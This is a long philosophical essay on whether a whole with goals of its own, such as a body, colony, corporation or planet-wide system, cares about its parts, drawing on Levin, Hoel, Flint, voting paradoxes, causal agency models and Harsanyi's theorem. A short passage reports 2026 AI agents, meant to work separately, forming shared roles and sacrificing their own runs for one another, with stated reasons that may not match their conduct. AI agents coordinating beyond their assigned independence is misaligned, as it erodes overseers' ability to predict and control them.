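# Whether a larger system with its own goals threatens the interests of its parts

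## The argument that a larger system may not care about its parts

A human body consists of cells, each of which feeds itself, repairs itself and reacts to its surroundings. An ant colony consists of ants, and a firm or a state consists of people. The larger system often does things that none of its members could do alone, and sometimes it seems to pursue goals that none of them has. Does a system that has taken in smaller agents and pursues its own goals have any stake in what is good for those agents? People already live inside many such systems, and some writers expect people to become parts of much larger ones.

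Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies, was interviewed on the podcast Musing Mind in the episode *Collective intelligence from cells to economies to the cosmos with Michael Levin* (2 May 2022). Near the end, the host, Oshan Jarow, asked whether people should worry about being swept up into higher-level systems such as cities, social media or something planet-wide. Levin thought they should, and his reasoning went roughly as follows.

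Nobody knows what the goals of a new collective intelligence will be, because nobody knows where goals come from. For an evolved animal, one can take the shortcut of saying that animals with other goals died out, but a new collective has no such history. Its goals may also lie in a space where the goals of its parts make no sense at all. Levin's example is a rock climber who wants to get fit, impress somebody and have a hobby, and who rubs many cells off his palms on the way up. The cells die, and he never worries about them. Levin considers it "just as likely" that a person would end up inside a large system that does not care at all about the things people find important. He calls it a major risk that one can so easily join a bigger system with "none of your interests really at heart".

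The phrase about different spaces is easier to understand alongside a comparison Levin makes earlier in the interview, where he compares agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium can work towards a better local sugar concentration. A dog can pursue larger goals, but nobody will get it to care about what happens two towns away in three months. A human can worry about financial markets over the next century. A skin cell keeps its own chemistry within a workable range, but no level of acidity corresponds to impressing somebody, and the climber has no plans about the acidity of any particular cell. So the cell can be harmed without the two disagreeing about anything.

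Levin had warned listeners that his comments on systems larger than a human being were his own thoughts and that he had no research on the matter. The climber example illustrates a possibility but gives no information about how often it occurs.

### The worry that prompted the answer

Jarow had taken his question from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who was then Levin's colleague at Tufts. In spring 2022, Hoel published the essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Part of it discusses Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit and palaeontologist who hoped that humanity would grow together into a single global mind. Hoel found this idea beautiful as a young man but now finds it horrifying. His argument starts with patients whose surgeons cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. On a common interpretation, these patients then have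 two streams of consciousness. If cutting can turn one stream into two, reconnecting should at some point turn two into one, and the same should hold for two people whose brains are wired together. Hoel adds that a person is already a group mind made of neurons, and that single neurons are not conscious. He concludes that a part of a larger conscious system might end up unconsciously "enslaved" to it.

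People who repeat the remark, including Jarow, tend to read it as a warning about servants who do not know whom they serve. In the context of the essay, the warning is stronger, because Hoel fears that the parts would stop being conscious at all. He compares this outcome to the murder of billions. Levin describes something similar in the interview when he imagines fusing two brains. The two people would share their mental states, but neither would still exist, because a new creature would have replaced them.

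Levin's climber example differs from Hoel's scenario because the parts remain what they are until the rock scrapes them off. It also doesn't depend on contested ideas about consciousness, as Hoel's does. It requires only a whole that has goals and parts that can be harmed, and most of the argument can be made in those terms.

### Optimising systems, goals and absorption

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from many different starting points, and returns to its course when something disturbs it. This definition offers a way to answer the objection that a city or an economy can't "want" anything because only minds want things.

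His everyday example is a crew building a house. If the builders are sealed in a chamber with timber, tools, a blueprint, light, food, beds and suitable instructions and incentives, the chamber will come to contain a house that matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night, knocks down a wall and moves the timber, the crew fixes it the next day. Moving billiard balls, by contrast, have no particular state they return to. If one is pushed a few inches, they all come to rest somewhere else.

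Under this definition, an optimising system can be weaker or stronger. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak one, and the same ball with a robot that lifts it over obstacles is a stronger one. The system does not need a mind, since a tree qualifies by sprouting a new trunk after being cut down at the base. Nor does it need an identifiable component that does the steering. Flint considers a person who works to make money and would fail without a liver. He declines to say whether the liver is "the optimiser", because the property of being an optimising system belongs to the person and the surrounding economy together. A planet-wide system could therefore steer towards something without a central controller, a plan or an awareness of what it was doing.

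The definition is a proposal, not settled science. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, lists finding an exact definition among the group's core research problems. The proposal is precise enough here, and it treats a goal as the states a system steers towards, whether or not the system is aware of them. This is close to Levin's usage, in which a system cares about a state if it uses energy to bring about that state rather than another.

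Here, a whole is a larger system that has absorbed smaller agents, and a part is one of those agents. An agent is absorbed as it comes to depend on a whole and to act mainly in its service. This can go a long way without anyone's brain being physically connected to anything. John Danaher and Steve Petersen, two philosophers who defend the merging of minds, point out that an untrained chimpanzee will always outlive an untrained human in the wild. Humans need a shared stock of tools, techniques and tricks, which Danaher and Petersen call a "group mind" in passages from their paper collected on organism.earth. This shows dependence, but whether people also act mainly in the service of a whole is a separate question, and the answer varies widely between, for example, a hermit and a conscript.

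### What indifference is

A whole is indifferent to a part if it gives the part's interests no weight of their own and looks after the part only as far as this serves the whole's goals. An indifferent whole can therefore treat its parts very well as long as doing so serves those goals. Flint's sealed chamber, for example, contains food and beds. The beds are there because the target is a house and tired people build badly, though a builder inside might take the food and beds as a sign that somebody cares about builders. If the same crew could work without sleep, the house would go up just as well without beds.

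A larger system can also respond closely to what its parts do. Levin considered what a node in an artificial neural network would notice if it were complex enough to notice anything. (Such a network consists of many simple units, which a training procedure adjusts until the network as a whole performs a task.) Everything around the node would reward and punish it in great detail. If the network's task is to recognise cats, the node might learn that it is rewarded for picking out eyes, but it would have no idea what a cat is. The training shapes everything the node does, but what might be good for the node plays no role in it.

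Three other relations between a whole and its parts can leave the same damage behind, and people often run them together with indifference.

Hostility means that harm to the part is itself among the whole's goals. The climber has nothing against his skin.

Exploitation means that the whole gains from what the part loses. *Egregores* (gilch, 2023), a short wiki entry on collectives that behave like beings in their own right, seems to describe exploitation when it compares these collectives to predators or parasites and says that they often act against the interest of their own members. A parasite lives off its host, whereas the climber gains nothing from the loss of the cells, which is a by-product of something else. An exploiter may well be indifferent too, but it has a practical reason to watch the part's condition, since a dead host can no longer feed it.

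In an honest conflict of interests, the whole gives weight to the part's interests and still decides against it. For example, a town may flood a farm to make a reservoir even after it has counted the farmer's loss, looked for another valley and offered him land elsewhere.

One way to tell hostility, concern, exploitation and indifference apart is to ask what the whole would do if it found another route to its goal that served it equally well and didn't harm the part. A hostile whole would refuse the new route. A whole that gives the part some weight would take it, even if it were slightly worse for the whole. An exploitative whole that gained equally from both routes would take the new one only if it had some other reason to. An indifferent whole has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on habit or chance. Indifference can therefore be hard for the parts to detect while the whole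 happens to take the harmless route most of the time.

### Three senses of interest

A part's interest is whatever makes things go better or worse for it. Three different things answer to that description.

- Fitness: how many surviving descendants the part leaves. Biologists usually mean this when they speak of the interests of a cell or an ant.
- Welfare: how well the part's life goes for it, which includes at least whether it suffers.
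- Self-direction: how far the part's own aims and decisions settle what it does.

Fitness, welfare and self-direction can conflict even in a single animal. Hoel mentions octopus mothers, whose bodies begin a programmed decline shortly before the young hatch, and he explains it as a safeguard against mothers eating their offspring. If he is right, the decline is good for the mother's fitness, but it is terrible for her welfare and she has no say in it. Welfare can also be high when self-direction is lost. Hoel cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs keep everyone happy and nobody is allowed to live a recognisably human life. *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, in Philosophy Now, describes a milder version, in which cooperation secures basic well-being for everyone and the worry is that individuals will lose their free will.

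The distinction affects how much the climber example can show. A skin cell can live or die and can divide or fail to divide, so something like fitness applies to it, but hardly anyone believes that it suffers. The climber's unconcern may be reasonable for that reason, so a reader can accept the example without agreeing that a whole would be equally unconcerned about parts that can suffer and make plans. The structure of the example still carries over, in that the climber's goals leave the cell out and he would need some additional reason to consider it.

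Levin himself points out that the judgment depends on who makes it. To a free-living amoeba, he says, the cells of a human body would look like laboratory rats compared with wild ones, weaker versions that would quickly die on their own. The human thinks the arrangement is splendid and does not worry about what his cells can no longer do. A larger system's report that all is well is therefore poor evidence of how its parts are doing.

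### The argument in premises

Levin gave his answer in a few minutes of conversation and did not number his steps. With what it takes for granted written out, and with one step added that it needs, the argument runs:

1. A group can have goals of its own.
2. Nothing ensures that these goals include the interests of the group's parts.
3. A whole can sacrifice the parts it has absorbed.
4. Absorbed parts lose the means to leave.
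5. Planet-wide wholes with humans as their parts are forming or could form.
6. What has protected human parts so far can lapse.

Therefore humans may become parts of a whole that sacrifices their interests, and by then they may be unable to prevent it.

Premise 1 requires collective agents, meaning groups whose behaviour an observer can predict well by ascribing beliefs and goals to the group itself. A goal shared by the group's members is not enough. If "the goal of the firm" is only shorthand for what its owners and staff want, there is no separate party that could be indifferent to anyone.

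Levin relies most on premise 2. As worded above, it denies only that wholes are guaranteed to serve their parts, and leaves open how often they do. Levin's "just as likely" is a stronger claim about frequency, and ignorance of where goals come from does not establish it. Hoel gives another reason for doubt in *The planetary egregore passes you*, a later essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. ("Egregore" is an occultists' word for a group mind.) He argues that natural selection shaped individual minds over hundreds of millions of years, but a single global mind would face weak selection or none, so there is little reason to expect it to have sane goals. He also thinks the small habits and foibles that make up most of a personality are as useless to a group mind as one ant's preferences are to the colony.

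The argument needs premise 3 to get from indifference to harm, because a whole might give its parts no weight and still never have occasion to hurt them. The climber loses some skin every time he touches the rock, and he can tolerate this because his body makes more. The premise covers both losses that serve the whole's goals and losses that are side effects.

Premise 4 rules out leaving, which would give a member some protection from a bad arrangement even if nobody in charge cared about him. Levin's remark about cells that could not survive alone is relevant to this premise, as is the "complexity drain" hypothesis that parts lose abilities once the whole provides for them. Jarow put the hypothesis to Levin, who thinks evolution more often makes the parts of a body more capable but added that the worry stands either way.

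Premise 5 extends the argument from cells to people, and the sources are most speculative here. Hoel suggests that social media might slowly be binding people into something like a group mind. In the same essay, he calls a version of the idea most likely "a ridiculous rationalization" of the times, though he doesn't dismiss it outright. The premise requires only a planet-wide optimising system in Flint's sense, not a group mind. People must depend on the system and mainly work for it, whether or not it is conscious.

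Premise 6 is added to answer an easy reply to everything above, which is that people have lived inside tribes, churches, empires and companies for thousands of years, and many have done well out of it. The argument has to explain why this record might not continue. The usual explanation is that two things have protected people, and both depend on circumstances that can change. The first is an outside option, meaning what a part could get by leaving the whole or refusing to cooperate. The second is that wholes have needed people because they had no substitute, meaning nothing else that could do the same work.

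Premises 1 to 4 are general claims about wholes and parts, and evidence from bodies, insect colonies and human organisations bears on them. The last two premises concern humans now and in the future. Someone could accept the first four for cells but reject the conclusion for people, arguing that people can write constitutions, go on strike and notice what is happening to them.

### What would make the risk serious

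The argument concludes that a larger system may not care about its parts, which can be true even if the risk deserves no attention. Whether the risk deserves attention depends on how likely it is, how bad the outcome would be, and whether anyone could undo it.

A person can find each of the argument's six premises quite plausible and still doubt that all six are true. As an illustration, with figures that come from no source, suppose each premise has a 90 per cent probability if the ones before it are true. The probability that all six hold is then about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to about 26 per cent. Even if all six hold, they show only that the bad outcome is possible, and one would still have to ask how often wholes of this kind harm their parts.

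How bad it would be depends on which interests suffer. A whole that kept people healthy and content while making all their decisions would damage their self-direction but might serve their welfare, and people disagree about how to rate such a life. A whole that wore people out and discarded them would harm their interests in all three senses. Some people do not see closer union as a loss. In a paper that Danaher introduced in *In defence of hivemind society* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), Danaher and Petersen make a positive case for wanting to merge one's mind with the minds of others. They present merging as a perfected form of intimacy, and they argue that a society that wants to keep its present wealth and ability to solve problems will need more unity than it has now. Jarow, in a comment he added after the recording, observed that many religious people find deep relief in the thought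 of belonging to something larger with purposes of its own.

The harder a harmful arrangement is to reverse, the longer it is likely to last and the more total harm it does. To use illustrative numbers again, an arrangement with a 10 per cent chance of ending in any given year lasts ten years on average, and one with a 1 per cent chance lasts a hundred. Flint's framework helps identify what would lower that chance. A strong optimising system returns to its course after disturbances, including attempts at reform. The chance of reform then depends largely on what Flint calls retargetability, which is whether a small change can give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase is easy to retarget because its goal is stored in a few memory cells, but a tree is hard to retarget because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. A larger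 system with no headquarters would be hard to retarget in the same way.

The parts, like every optimising system, also have what Flint calls an "outer rim", beyond which they can no longer recover. He describes a system that crosses its rim as dying. Human communities recover from a great deal, but a population that had lost the skills to live apart from the whole might not recover from that loss.

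To leave in time, people would also have to notice that they belonged to a larger system with its own goals. Levin does not know whether a part can find this out, and he suspects, but cannot prove, that some theorem like Gödel's prevents it from understanding what those goals are. Hoel argues that everything in a person's stream of thought normally belongs to that person, so the members of a group mind might take its thoughts and feelings for their own. If either is right, people could miss the period when leaving was still easy.

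## When a group has goals of its own

Newspapers report that a country wants a trade deal or that a company is trying to enter a new market, and readers don't usually take this to mean that the country or company has a mind. Testing premise 1 requires a way to tell whether such a sentence is true of the group itself or only summarizes what a few ministers or managers want.

### The intentional stance

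The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for goals that applies to any system, whatever it is made of. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the laws of physics and the positions of the parts. Taking the design stance means relying on what the thing is for. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever would best serve those goals if the beliefs were true. For a chess computer, the physical stance would require tracking every voltage, and the design stance would require reading the program. The intentional stance requires only assuming that the computer wants to win and can see the board. If those assumptions keep predicting its moves, then on Dennett's view the computer has the goal of winning, whether or not anyone can find that goal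 inside the machine.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, applies this test to agents made of other agents. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, he calls a system an agent if a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" gives a good idea of where the cat will go next in six words, whereas a physical description of the cat would be very long. He finds the same pattern in corporations, social movements and bodies, and he is interested in cases where the short description works for both the larger system and the agents inside it.

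An ant colony is a fairly easy case. If someone lays a brick across the trail between a nest and some spilled sugar, observers can predict that the colony will find another way to the sugar, even if they don't know what any particular ant will do. No ant needs to have an idea of the whole route. A corporation is similar. If its main supplier goes bankrupt, outsiders expect it to find another one, and they don't need to know which employee will make the calls.

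When a few hundred strangers cross a railway station, ascribing a goal to the crowd predicts nothing that its members' separate goals don't already predict. Saying that the crowd wants to reach the platforms, the taxis and the coffee stand only lists what the people in it want. If the coffee stand closes, those who wanted coffee change direction and everybody else walks on.

Groups between the colony and the crowd pass the test to varying degrees. Kulveit also set out his ideas in a written dialogue with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One reader commented that mobs, corporations and countries are generally a bit less like agents than humans are, so a theory might need to treat agency as a spectrum. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from a set of agents who merely happen to be together.

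He also thinks that the mathematics for the relation is missing. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences produce a joint result, but the result is usually something like a contract or a decision, which cannot want anything from the members. A corporation can want its employees to be more loyal, and Kulveit would like a formalism that can express this and what it means for the larger agent to be kind to the smaller ones.

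### A conclusion that most members reject

A short description of a group could still be a summary of its members' views. A small voting puzzle is usually used to show that a group's views can differ from those of its members.

The three trustees of a charity have to decide whether to open a night shelter. They agree that they should open it if the town needs a shelter (p) and the charity can afford one (q). They vote as follows.

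| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each trustee's views are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The charity would contradict itself if it adopted all three majority verdicts, so it has to choose which ones to follow. If the trustees vote only on the conclusion, the charity rejects the shelter. If they vote on p and on q, and the charity derives the conclusion from those votes, it accepts a conclusion that two of its three trustees reject. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

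A similar puzzle arose earlier in law. Philip Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, repeats an example in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. The first judge accepts only the first ground, the second judge only the second, and the third judge neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one. Because the grounds are joined by "or" rather than "and", voting on each ground separately leads the court to refuse a retrial that most of its judges support.

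Always voting on the conclusion avoids the trouble for a group that makes one decision and dissolves, but not for a group that lasts. The trustees of a lasting charity will decide in March whether a shelter is needed and in June whether it is affordable, and record both decisions. When a donor asks in September whether the charity accepts that a shelter is needed and affordable, the answer that follows from the minutes will differ from the result of a fresh vote. The trustees can reopen the earlier votes, but if they never let earlier decisions bind later ones, the charity will soon hold contradictory positions and nobody will be able to make an agreement with it.

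In *Group agency and supervenience*, Christian List and Pettit draw a more modest conclusion from such cases than the phrase "minds of their own" might suggest. They hold that a group's judgements depend entirely on its members' whole sets of judgements. The members' views on one proposition do not, in general, settle the group's view on that proposition.

On a second board, Ana votes as before, but Ben and Carla vote no on everything. This board splits on "p and q" as the first one did, with one vote for and two against. But p and q now each fail, so a board that votes on premises rejects the shelter. Someone who knew only the three votes on the conclusion could not tell the two boards apart, but could easily work out each charity's position if given all nine votes and the rule. List and Pettit accept this, and they describe group agency as not mysterious.

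The charity now has a judgement that most of its trustees do not share, but a judgement is not yet a goal. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List defines an agent as having three components: states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. The vote on need and cost supplies only the first. Three geologists could vote in the same way on whether a hillside is stable without having any goal as a group or acting on the result.

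The trustees could also vote on aims. Let p be "we should keep the food bank" and q be "we should open a shelter". Ana wants both. Ben and Carla each want the charity to do one thing well, but disagree about which. The votes in the table stay the same. If the trustees vote on each project separately, both pass, and the charity commits itself to a programme that two of its three trustees oppose.

Even that resolution may be recorded in the minutes and never acted on. By Flint's definition, the charity has the goal once it steers towards it, by looking for another building when the first one falls through and by replacing the shelter's manager when she resigns. Many resolutions never get that far, and we can't tell from the voting puzzle which ones do.

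### A test that changes something

A group's past behaviour can fit a goal by accident. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, therefore ask whether treating the group as one agent predicts how it will behave after something in its situation changes. Their criterion goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a detailed causal model of the members. It contains what happens (each member's actions and their results) and, separately, the mechanism behind each of these, such as the policy by which a member chooses. Keeping the two apart allows a member to adopt a new policy because something elsewhere in the system works differently.
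2. Say what counts as an agent. Take a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. A decision-maker is an agent with that utility function if, however the other mechanisms are set, it adopts a policy with the highest expected score. (This is the "best response" of game theory.)
3. Draw a smaller model in which one variable stands for many, for example one level of pollution for the votes of a whole country. This takes two dictionaries: one that translates events in the detailed model into events in the small one, and one that does the same for changes to the mechanisms.
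4. Compare two routes. On the first, change a mechanism in the detailed model, let the members settle down, and translate the result. On the second, translate the change and work out the result in the small model. Both routes must give the same probabilities for every change that the dictionary covers.
5. If they do, check whether the variable that stands for the group is an agent by the standard in step 2.

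In symbols, step 4 requires P(τ(V)) after a change y to equal P(V\*) after the change ω(y). V and V\* are the variables of the detailed model and the small model, τ translates events, and ω translates changes.

Without a further condition, even a stone would count as an agent, because under a utility function that gives all outcomes the same score, whatever the stone does is the best it could do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

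Their clearest example is actor-critic, a design for learning systems in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to obtain reward. They are a little like a cook who cares only about the taster's approval and a taster who cares only about correctly guessing how much the guests will enjoy the food. The kitchen as a whole will behave as if it wanted to please the guests.

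In the example, the action affects the reward by changing the state of the world, so the system intuitively has an incentive to influence that state. But a standard graphical test for such incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a version with a single decision, that a smaller model with one agent is a valid abstraction of the pair and that this agent's utility is the reward, so the incentive belongs to the actor and critic together.

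An actor and a critic that together pursue reward are a very clear example of a group goal, because neither member has the goal and the explanation doesn't depend on consciousness or team spirit. The example shows that such goals are possible, but it gives little idea of how often they arise unplanned, because engineers build the pair to pursue reward.

#### Countries that vote on pollution

A second example asks how far a country resembles a single agent. In a simulation, every citizen gets some benefit from the pollution q that their own country emits and suffers from the world's total pollution Q. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², with different values of a, b and d for different people. The small model gives each country a formula of the same shape, Aq − Bq² − DQ². If a country chooses the level of pollution that is best by that formula, given what the others do, then

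q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Suppose two countries each have A = 4, B = 1 and D = 0.5, and each emits 1 unit. A tax then lowers A in the first country to 2. That country's pollution falls to 0.25 and the second country's rises to 1.25, although nobody in the second country has changed their mind. Someone who treats the second country as an agent can predict its reaction without asking its citizens.

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, changed the citizens' preferences in many ways, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the countries' goals. They compared three ways for a country to choose its pollution level. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report how much each level is worth to them, the country adopts the level with the highest total, and payments discourage lying. Under median voting, the middle proposal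 wins. Under the random dictator method, one randomly chosen citizen decides for everybody. As a baseline, they assumed that pollution stays where it was before the preferences changed.

| Method of decision | Mean error, country as agent | Mean error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

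Treating the country as one agent is useful under the first two methods. Under the third, it works slightly worse than assuming that nothing will change. So whether a population amounts to a collective agent can depend on how it makes decisions, even if the people are much the same.

The figures come from a proof of concept with simple assumptions, including that all 1,000 citizens reach an equilibrium where none of them could do better by acting differently. The citizens' preferences take 3,000 numbers to write down and the countries' behaviour depends on only ten, but these numbers overstate the compression because the neural network has to translate one into the other. The failure of the random dictator partly reflects the difficulty of learning that translation for a process that involves a lottery.

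#### What fixed rules rule out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If every member keeps the same policy however someone alters the rest of the system, and the small model preserves all the information the members act on, then the group doesn't adapt either, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

This makes the ant colony a harder case than it seemed. If each ant follows fixed rules for its whole life, the result may imply that the colony isn't an agent in this strict sense, even though it gets round the brick, because the rules already cover bricks and no new policy is needed. Real ants learn a little, and natural selection changes their rules over many generations, so whether the colony counts as an agent depends on the timescale. It can also depend on the notion of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues show that some groups fail under best response but pass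 under another standard.

#### AI agents that put the group first

Some evidence comes from AI agents that nobody meant to form a group. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately developed shared conventions and roles. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of them accepted setbacks in their own runs to get information useful to the others. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, sees in this "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation", and warns that the agents' written reasons may not have caused their behaviour.

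### Doubts about group goals

A sceptic could accept most of this and still hold that "the charity wants a shelter" is only a way of speaking. On this view, people cast every vote and sign every cheque, and a full description of what they did already includes everything the charity did.

The sceptic is right that a group consists of nothing besides its members, and List and Pettit would agree. But the same reasoning would also imply that individual people have no goals, since their neurons do everything that they do. It is much easier to predict a neighbour's behaviour by asking what she wants than by studying her neurons, and Jørgensen and colleagues use this comparison to justify their treatment of groups. Premise 1 requires only that a group steer towards something its members are not steering towards, as the actor and the critic together do.

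The sceptic's description fits some groups better, though. When a sole owner runs a workshop and the staff do as he says, "the workshop wants to expand" means that he wants to expand it. A good way to tell whose goal it is is to see what happens when the people change. If a new owner prefers a quiet life and the workshop stops growing, the goal was the old owner's. But if a large company keeps pursuing growth under three chief executives with quite different tastes, because lenders, shareholders and bonus schemes push each of them back towards it, it makes more sense to ascribe the goal to the company.

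Disagreement between a group and its members is a useful sign that the group has a goal of its own, but a group can have one without it. Kulveit gave the example of cults when he spoke to Filan. Cult members tend to approve of what they are doing, so comparing their wishes with the cult's would show no difference. Kulveit thinks it can make sense to see them as slightly more robotic humans who carry out a strategy that benefits the cult. If so, it is more informative to look at how their wishes came to match the cult's. The recruits came to want what the cult wanted, rather than the cult changing to suit them.

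#### Patterns without an aim

Large numbers of people also produce orderly results that no one intends. Students who take a short cut across a lawn wear a path into it, and if the gardener reseeds the grass, the path comes back. Each student wants only to save half a minute. That explains both the path and its return without assuming that the student body has a goal, even though the path's return resembles the persistence of a system with a target.

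Markets are harder to dismiss. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat moves towards a level at which buyers want as much as sellers have, and it does so from many starting points. Such a market is an optimising system by Flint's definition, and its goal, in his thin sense, is the balance between supply and demand. Grinbaum notes that markets and queues exist only through what individuals do but still constrain those individuals. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might intuitively regard as a team.

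The intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as goals, but attributing beliefs to a market usually does not help predict what it will do. For example, crediting the wheat market with beliefs about the harvest predicts the price no better than supply and demand curves do. A typical market therefore has a goal but is not a collective agent, so it does not support premise 1, though a planet-wide market could still matter for premise 5.

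Conversely, every member of a group can act for a reason while the group has no goal, even in the thin sense. One reader of Kulveit's dialogue proposed a toy model in which a decision shows intent if it is the single best choice for some combination of beliefs and preferences. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If both players choose by tossing their coins, each shows intent, because tossing is the best choice for a player who expects her opponent to guess any predictable choice.

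The pair does not show intent. Their joint behaviour is a lottery over four combinations, and choosing the best of the four outright would serve any goal at least as well, so the lottery is never the single best choice. If both players simply picked a side, the pair would show intent too, at least by this very permissive standard.

#### Is the extra agent any use?

Another reader of the dialogue doubted the whole approach. This reader wrote that one can model a human mind as a collection of smaller agents, but that it's "not doing much useful work", and that neuroscientists have taken to the idea much less than computer scientists have. The reader expected the same of early advanced AI systems, whose components would have different abilities without being much like agents. In a third comment, a reader cautioned against using one framework for all levels, since in physics the rules that hold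 for small things can break down completely at a larger scale.

The first comment is about agents inside a mind, whereas premise 1 is about agents above one, but the same worry applies. If calling a country an agent isn't useful, we should stop doing it. The pollution example shows that this usefulness can be measured. Calling the group an agent was very useful under two of the decision methods and worse than useless under the third, so the objection succeeds against some groups and fails against others. The comment about physics is a good reason not to expect any goals a group has to resemble a person's. Such a difference wouldn't make premise 1 less true, but it would make the goals harder to guess.

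### Which groups pass

Premise 1 needs only one clear case, and the actor and the critic provide one. Among human groups, the best candidates are organisations whose rules, records and incentives keep them pursuing the same goals as members come and go. An established corporation usually qualifies. The charity also qualifies if earlier votes bind later ones and it acts on the result. A country qualifies to the extent that its institutions turn many preferences into one fairly steady policy.

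The ant colony easily passes Dennett's test but may pass the causal test only over many generations. Markets have goals in Flint's thin sense, but treating them as believers is rarely useful. The AI agents of 2026 fall in between because they had roles and commitments that outlasted individual agents but, as Grinbaum points out, no unified procedure for forming decisions.

The workshop fails the test because its goal is the owner's. The students on the lawn and the two coin-tossers also fail, as does, on the present evidence, the country that draws its dictator by lot. The strangers in the railway station fail too, but that could change within an hour. Suppose the trains stop running and the strangers choose a few people to hire coaches. If those people find another company when the first one lets them down, the crowd will have started to behave like an agent.

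## Whether a group's goals must include its members' interests

The stranded passengers who hire coaches together all want to get home, so their group pursues that goal. Many groups get their first goals from their members in this way, but Premise 2 of the argument is that nothing ensures this. A well-known theorem in economics seems to contradict the premise, because it derives what a group wants from what its members want, using assumptions that look mild.

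### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three assumptions:

- Every member maximises expected utility. This means that one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the member always prefers the gamble with the higher average, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.
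- The group also maximises expected utility, with utilities of its own.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Pareto indifference allows a member's weight to be positive, zero or negative. A group with a negative weight for some member likes what that member dislikes. Every weight is positive under a stronger Pareto condition, which adds that the group prefers one gamble to another if at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference.

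The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from by dividing fruit between two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut has utility 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability 0.8 and a coconut otherwise. An apple then has utility 0.8 for her. Suppose that a strawberry, measured in the same way, has utility 0.6 for Bob. For the group, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Let a banana for one person and a coconut for the other score 0.5, whoever gets the banana. (The numbers are illustrative.) The group's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry then follows in four steps:

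1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails brings them both coconuts. In the other, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry either way. Neither of them minds which toss they get, so the group can't mind either.
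2. Two coconuts score 0. The score for apple and strawberry together must therefore equal the score for Ann's apple with a coconut for Bob, plus the score for Bob's strawberry with a coconut for Ann.
3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 0.8 chance of a banana, and Bob has a coconut in both cases. Her apple with his coconut therefore scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By the same reasoning, his strawberry with her coconut scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
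4. The apple and the strawberry together score 0.7.

Critics tend to dislike the step with the two coin tosses, which does not allow the group to care whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or one is lucky at the other's expense. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but not for gambles. Others reject the axioms of expected utility, especially independence, which holds that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better.

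### Where the whole's own goals come in

Even someone who accepts expected utility for everybody can doubt that real wholes satisfy Pareto indifference, which requires a whole to be indifferent between two outcomes whenever all its parts are. Levin's climber violates this condition whenever he goes climbing. His skin cells lose as much on the rock whether or not the person he wants to impress is watching, but he would much rather have her watch. Any whole that wants something its parts are indifferent to violates the condition in the same way. Levin's point about goals in a different space describes an extreme case of this.

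Harsanyi knowingly left out any interests a group might have apart from its members' interests. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Pareto principle an expression of ethical individualism, which makes no appeal to what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". He was proposing how people should judge what is good for a society, whether or not actual states or firms judge that way. His theorem describes the goals of a whole that has no separate interests, so it can't refute premise 2, which is about wholes that may have them.

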